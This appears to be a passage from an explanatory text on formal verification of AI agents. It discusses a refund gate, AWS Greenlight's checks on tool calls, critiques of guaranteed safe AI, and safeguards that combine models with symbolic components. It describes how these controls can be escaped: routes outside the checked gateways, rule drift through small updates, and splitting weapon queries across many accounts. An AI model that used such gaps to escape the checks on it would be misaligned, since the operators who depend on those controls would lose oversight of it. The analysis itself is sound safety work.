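Updates to tools are easy to overlook because they can break a guarantee without changing the gate's code. Suppose the payment provider's new software reads amounts in dollars instead of cents. The gate approves a refund of 3000, meaning $30, and the provider pays $3,000. The proof would still succeed if an engineer reran it, because it assumes that the provider never sends more than the gate approved. The shop's tests would also miss the fault, because they use a fake provider. A one-cent refund through the real provider would reveal it, because the provider would send a dollar.

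A new policy can be violated the moment it takes effect. Suppose the shop lowers the daily limit to $500 at noon, when the day's refunds already total $800. The gate correctly refuses every further refund, but G(`today` ≤ $500) is already false. The induction started from midnight, when all the totals were zero, so it doesn't cover a policy that starts with a total of $800. The shop can either wait until midnight to change the limit or claim only, for the first day, that the gate accepts no refund that would take the total above $500.

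### Applying the questions to AWS Greenlight

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, released a preview of a service called Greenlight on 1 December 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes how it works:

1. A company selects materials such as procedures, security standards and logs of tool calls, and a language model drafts policies from them.
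2. Automated reasoning flags rules that conflict and finds paths to resources outside the agent's approved access.
3. Before accepting a change, the company can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block.
4. A gateway or a sandbox outside the agent checks every tool call against the approved policies. By default it blocks all tools and network destinations.

CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade report, adds an analyst's account of what is new. Before the rules take effect, a solver searches every order in which the agent could call its tools for one that breaks a rule. Rules can depend on what has already happened in a task, which plain Cedar policies do not allow. The service also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as permission to read customer records and permission to send files to an outside address.

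In *A 'Doctor Strange' moment for AI?* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Shawn Bice, a vice president at AWS, explains proof by comparing an agent to a chess player. In his example, an airline's agent can cancel, refund or change a ticket, and the airline adds a rule that it must never leave a passenger stranded. Automated reasoning considers "every possible move within that world model". The proof consists of showing that no sequence of moves breaks the rule.

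The words "within that world model" limit the claim considerably. A chessboard contains everything that matters in chess, but an airline's booking system leaves out things that matter to passengers, such as the weather. Greenlight could plausibly prove that the agent never cancels a passenger's only confirmed ticket, but that passenger can still be stranded if snow closes the airport. The agent could also leave people stranded by doing nothing after the airline cancels a flight, and a check on tool calls cannot force it to act.

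Some of the coverage makes stronger claims. In *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, Wheatley (2026) writes of "unbreakable rules" and "100% certainty". The article also reports that companies need to test each rule only once, because a policy that holds in one scenario holds in all of them. Taken literally, that claim is wrong, because one scenario is no evidence about the others. A company also has to check again whenever something changes.

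According to CBINEWS, AWS's own documentation is more careful and lists the assumptions behind each kind of result. The six questions give a mixed picture:

| Question | What the public description supports | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Property | No order of tool calls breaks a formal rule, if the solver reaches an answer | Anything without a rule, and checks that end without an answer |
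| Description | The analysis covers every order of calls | That each tool really does what it reports |
| Assumptions | The documentation lists them, down to how numbers are rounded | That they are true, for example that an identity check never returns "verified" by mistake |
| Trusted base | Enforcement sits outside the agent | That no other route exists, and that the gateway and sandbox have no flaws |
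| Version | The company approves each change to the policy | That the result still holds after a tool changes |
| Specification | Software flags conflicts, and people approve the rules | That the rules express what the company meant |

The gap in the trusted base matters most, because it concerns effect exclusivity, meaning whether the agent can act only through the channels being checked. AWS says that enforcement at its gateway covers all tool traffic that passes through the gateway. Greenlight's permission check likewise covers only the gateways and runtimes that the customer names, and does not confirm that the agent is unable to reach others. The customer has to ensure that separately, with firewalls and passwords.

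Consistency is also a modest standard for a set of rules. AWS checks draft rules for its gateway against the tools' formats, and looks for rules that are too permissive, too strict or impossible to satisfy. These checks are sensible, but the refund policy that accepted negative amounts contained no conflict or impossible condition. The same analyst concludes that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right. The advice to customers is to run new rules in a mode that only records what they would block, to give every rule a named owner, and to keep a person involved in anything irreversible until the rules have proved reliable. Running rules in this mode reveals false refusals, but it does much less to reveal a missing rule, because a missing rule blocks nothing.

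After deployment, Greenlight can propose new rules based on the agent's recent activity. A reviewer should ask which calls each update would newly allow and which it would block. Otherwise a series of small, reasonable updates could widen what the agent may do.

Lichtenberg points out that an agent with 99.9% accuracy at each step gets through 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Greenlight can stop the mistakes that break a rule, but not the others.

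### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about far more than tool calls. Their position paper groups several lines of research under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Each needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. The refund proof has a small version of each part, with its table of steps as the world model, its formula as the specification and its induction as the verifier.

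AI today has been compared with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes a legal ban on artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, similar to the ban on selling drugs without them.

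FAR.AI also published a reply, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The speaker, who maintained Hypothesis, a Python testing tool with about a million users, likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. The speaker also objects that even a small language model is far too large for verification tools. This does not affect the proof about the refund gate, which allows the AI to remain a black box, as Dalrymple and colleagues also do. *Provably Safe AI* describes another way around this limit, in which software extracts a readable program from a trained network and proves the program correct. Its example is a network that adds numbers, which the speaker calls a toy.

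The talk's more serious objection is that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody has to show that the model matches the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that we have nothing like complete symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology, and that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions.

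Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave several answers. The most concrete is that a guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee weakens quickly as *n* grows. With ε at 0.1% and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability is about 37%, the same figure as for the agent that makes one mistake in a thousand. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, which is hardest for events that nobody thought to include.

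They also suggest describing people by the set of actions they might take, without predicting which they will choose. The refund proof already does this, since the daily limit holds whatever customers write. But the method works only for properties that hold under every possible human response. Almost any advice could hurt somebody who reacts to it badly enough, so a verifier that considered every possible reaction would reject almost all advice.

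They also answer that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would itself show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to account for every plan that might. An accurate model inside an AI is also of little use to people who cannot read it. Their last and stronger answer is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least puts them in writing, where a reviewer can challenge them.

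The critics seem to be right about claims that depend on bodies, ecosystems or societies. *Formal Verification is Overrated* cites a proposal that machines that make DNA should first prove each sequence is safe for humans, and estimates that this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A machine could much more easily enforce a rule requiring a licensed laboratory's signature on each order. That rule would be worth having, but the laboratory would then have to judge the danger. Proofs work best on things people have already defined exactly, such as account balances, file permissions and signatures.

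### The value of a general-purpose agent

*Formal Verification is Overrated* also gives reasons to doubt that verified software could replace general AI. Ordinary programs will not outperform machine learning at the tasks it does best, so models will still do some risky work. Restricting AI to use as a tool would not last either, because anyone can turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer.

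Modular verification avoids part of this objection by keeping the model and restricting only its effects, and for refunds that is enough.

Verifying an agent in parts is not enough when the agent is an assistant that operates a web browser for its user. Its basic action is a click on the screen, which could close an advertisement or buy a plane ticket, depending on the page. Engineers could write a description for each important website, but people want such an assistant because it also works on sites that nobody has described. For now, critics of this approach have the better argument about agents like this. A spending limit at the user's bank would still hold, and it may be the most useful thing to verify.

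### Harm through a permitted action

An agent must call a tool to move money, delete a database or order a chemical, which is a strong argument for checking tool calls to prevent theft and sabotage. But an agent can also do harm with words it is allowed to send.

Suppose the refund agent's model still writes its own replies. A customer reports that the base of a kettle has cracked and asks whether it is safe to use until a replacement arrives. The model answers that it is. The reply goes to the right customer, moves no money and breaks none of the gate's rules, but the customer may get an electric shock. Banning the word "safe" would not prevent this, because the model could write "no problem" instead.

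The shop could prevent this harm. Its records show which products are electrical, so code could add a fixed warning to every reply about damage to one of them. The narrowed agent, whose model only chooses a label, could not give the false answer, though the customer would have to wait for staff. Both solutions work only if somebody has foreseen the danger. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world, and that people disagree about what counts as harm. They add that a rule against advice the AI believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs, and they see similar problems with a rule against lying.

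Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026), in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, propose verifying the conversation itself. Software would translate each of the agent's claims into logic and look for contradictions. Let *P* be the rules of the dialogue, *D* the agent's claims and *V* the properties that the developer requires. The conversation passes if

*P* ∪ *D* ∪ *V* ⊬ ⊥,

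which means that nobody can derive a contradiction from the three together. Suppose the agent writes in one message that water cannot get through a cracked base, and in another that a kettle is safe if water cannot get through its base. Neither message states that a cracked kettle is safe, but together they imply it. If *V* rules out that conclusion, the check fails.

This would catch errors that a filter on single messages misses. However, Nieves and colleagues list reliably translating real conversations into logic as an open problem. The method also tests consistency rather than truth, so the false answer passes if *V* contains nothing about cracked kettles.

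### Safeguards that need both kinds of component

*LLM Agentic System Safety Requires Hybrid Alignment* argues that some goals, such as not helping anyone produce weapons, require models and symbolic components to work together. Suppose a user asks one harmless-looking question a day for a month. A model given only the current conversation cannot detect the pattern. A database can store all thirty questions but cannot determine that the answers add up to instructions for a weapon. Both components can therefore work as designed while the agent gives the user those instructions.

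The proposed remedy is to train models to look for such records and use them, and to include in the records whatever experts in each field decide the models need. In the weapons example, engineers could prove that no answer leaves the agent until a model has received the account's full history and approved the answer, but not that the model recognises every dangerous combination. Its error rate would need to be measured with hostile users in mind. The history also covers an account rather than a person, so somebody with thirty accounts could ask one question from each.
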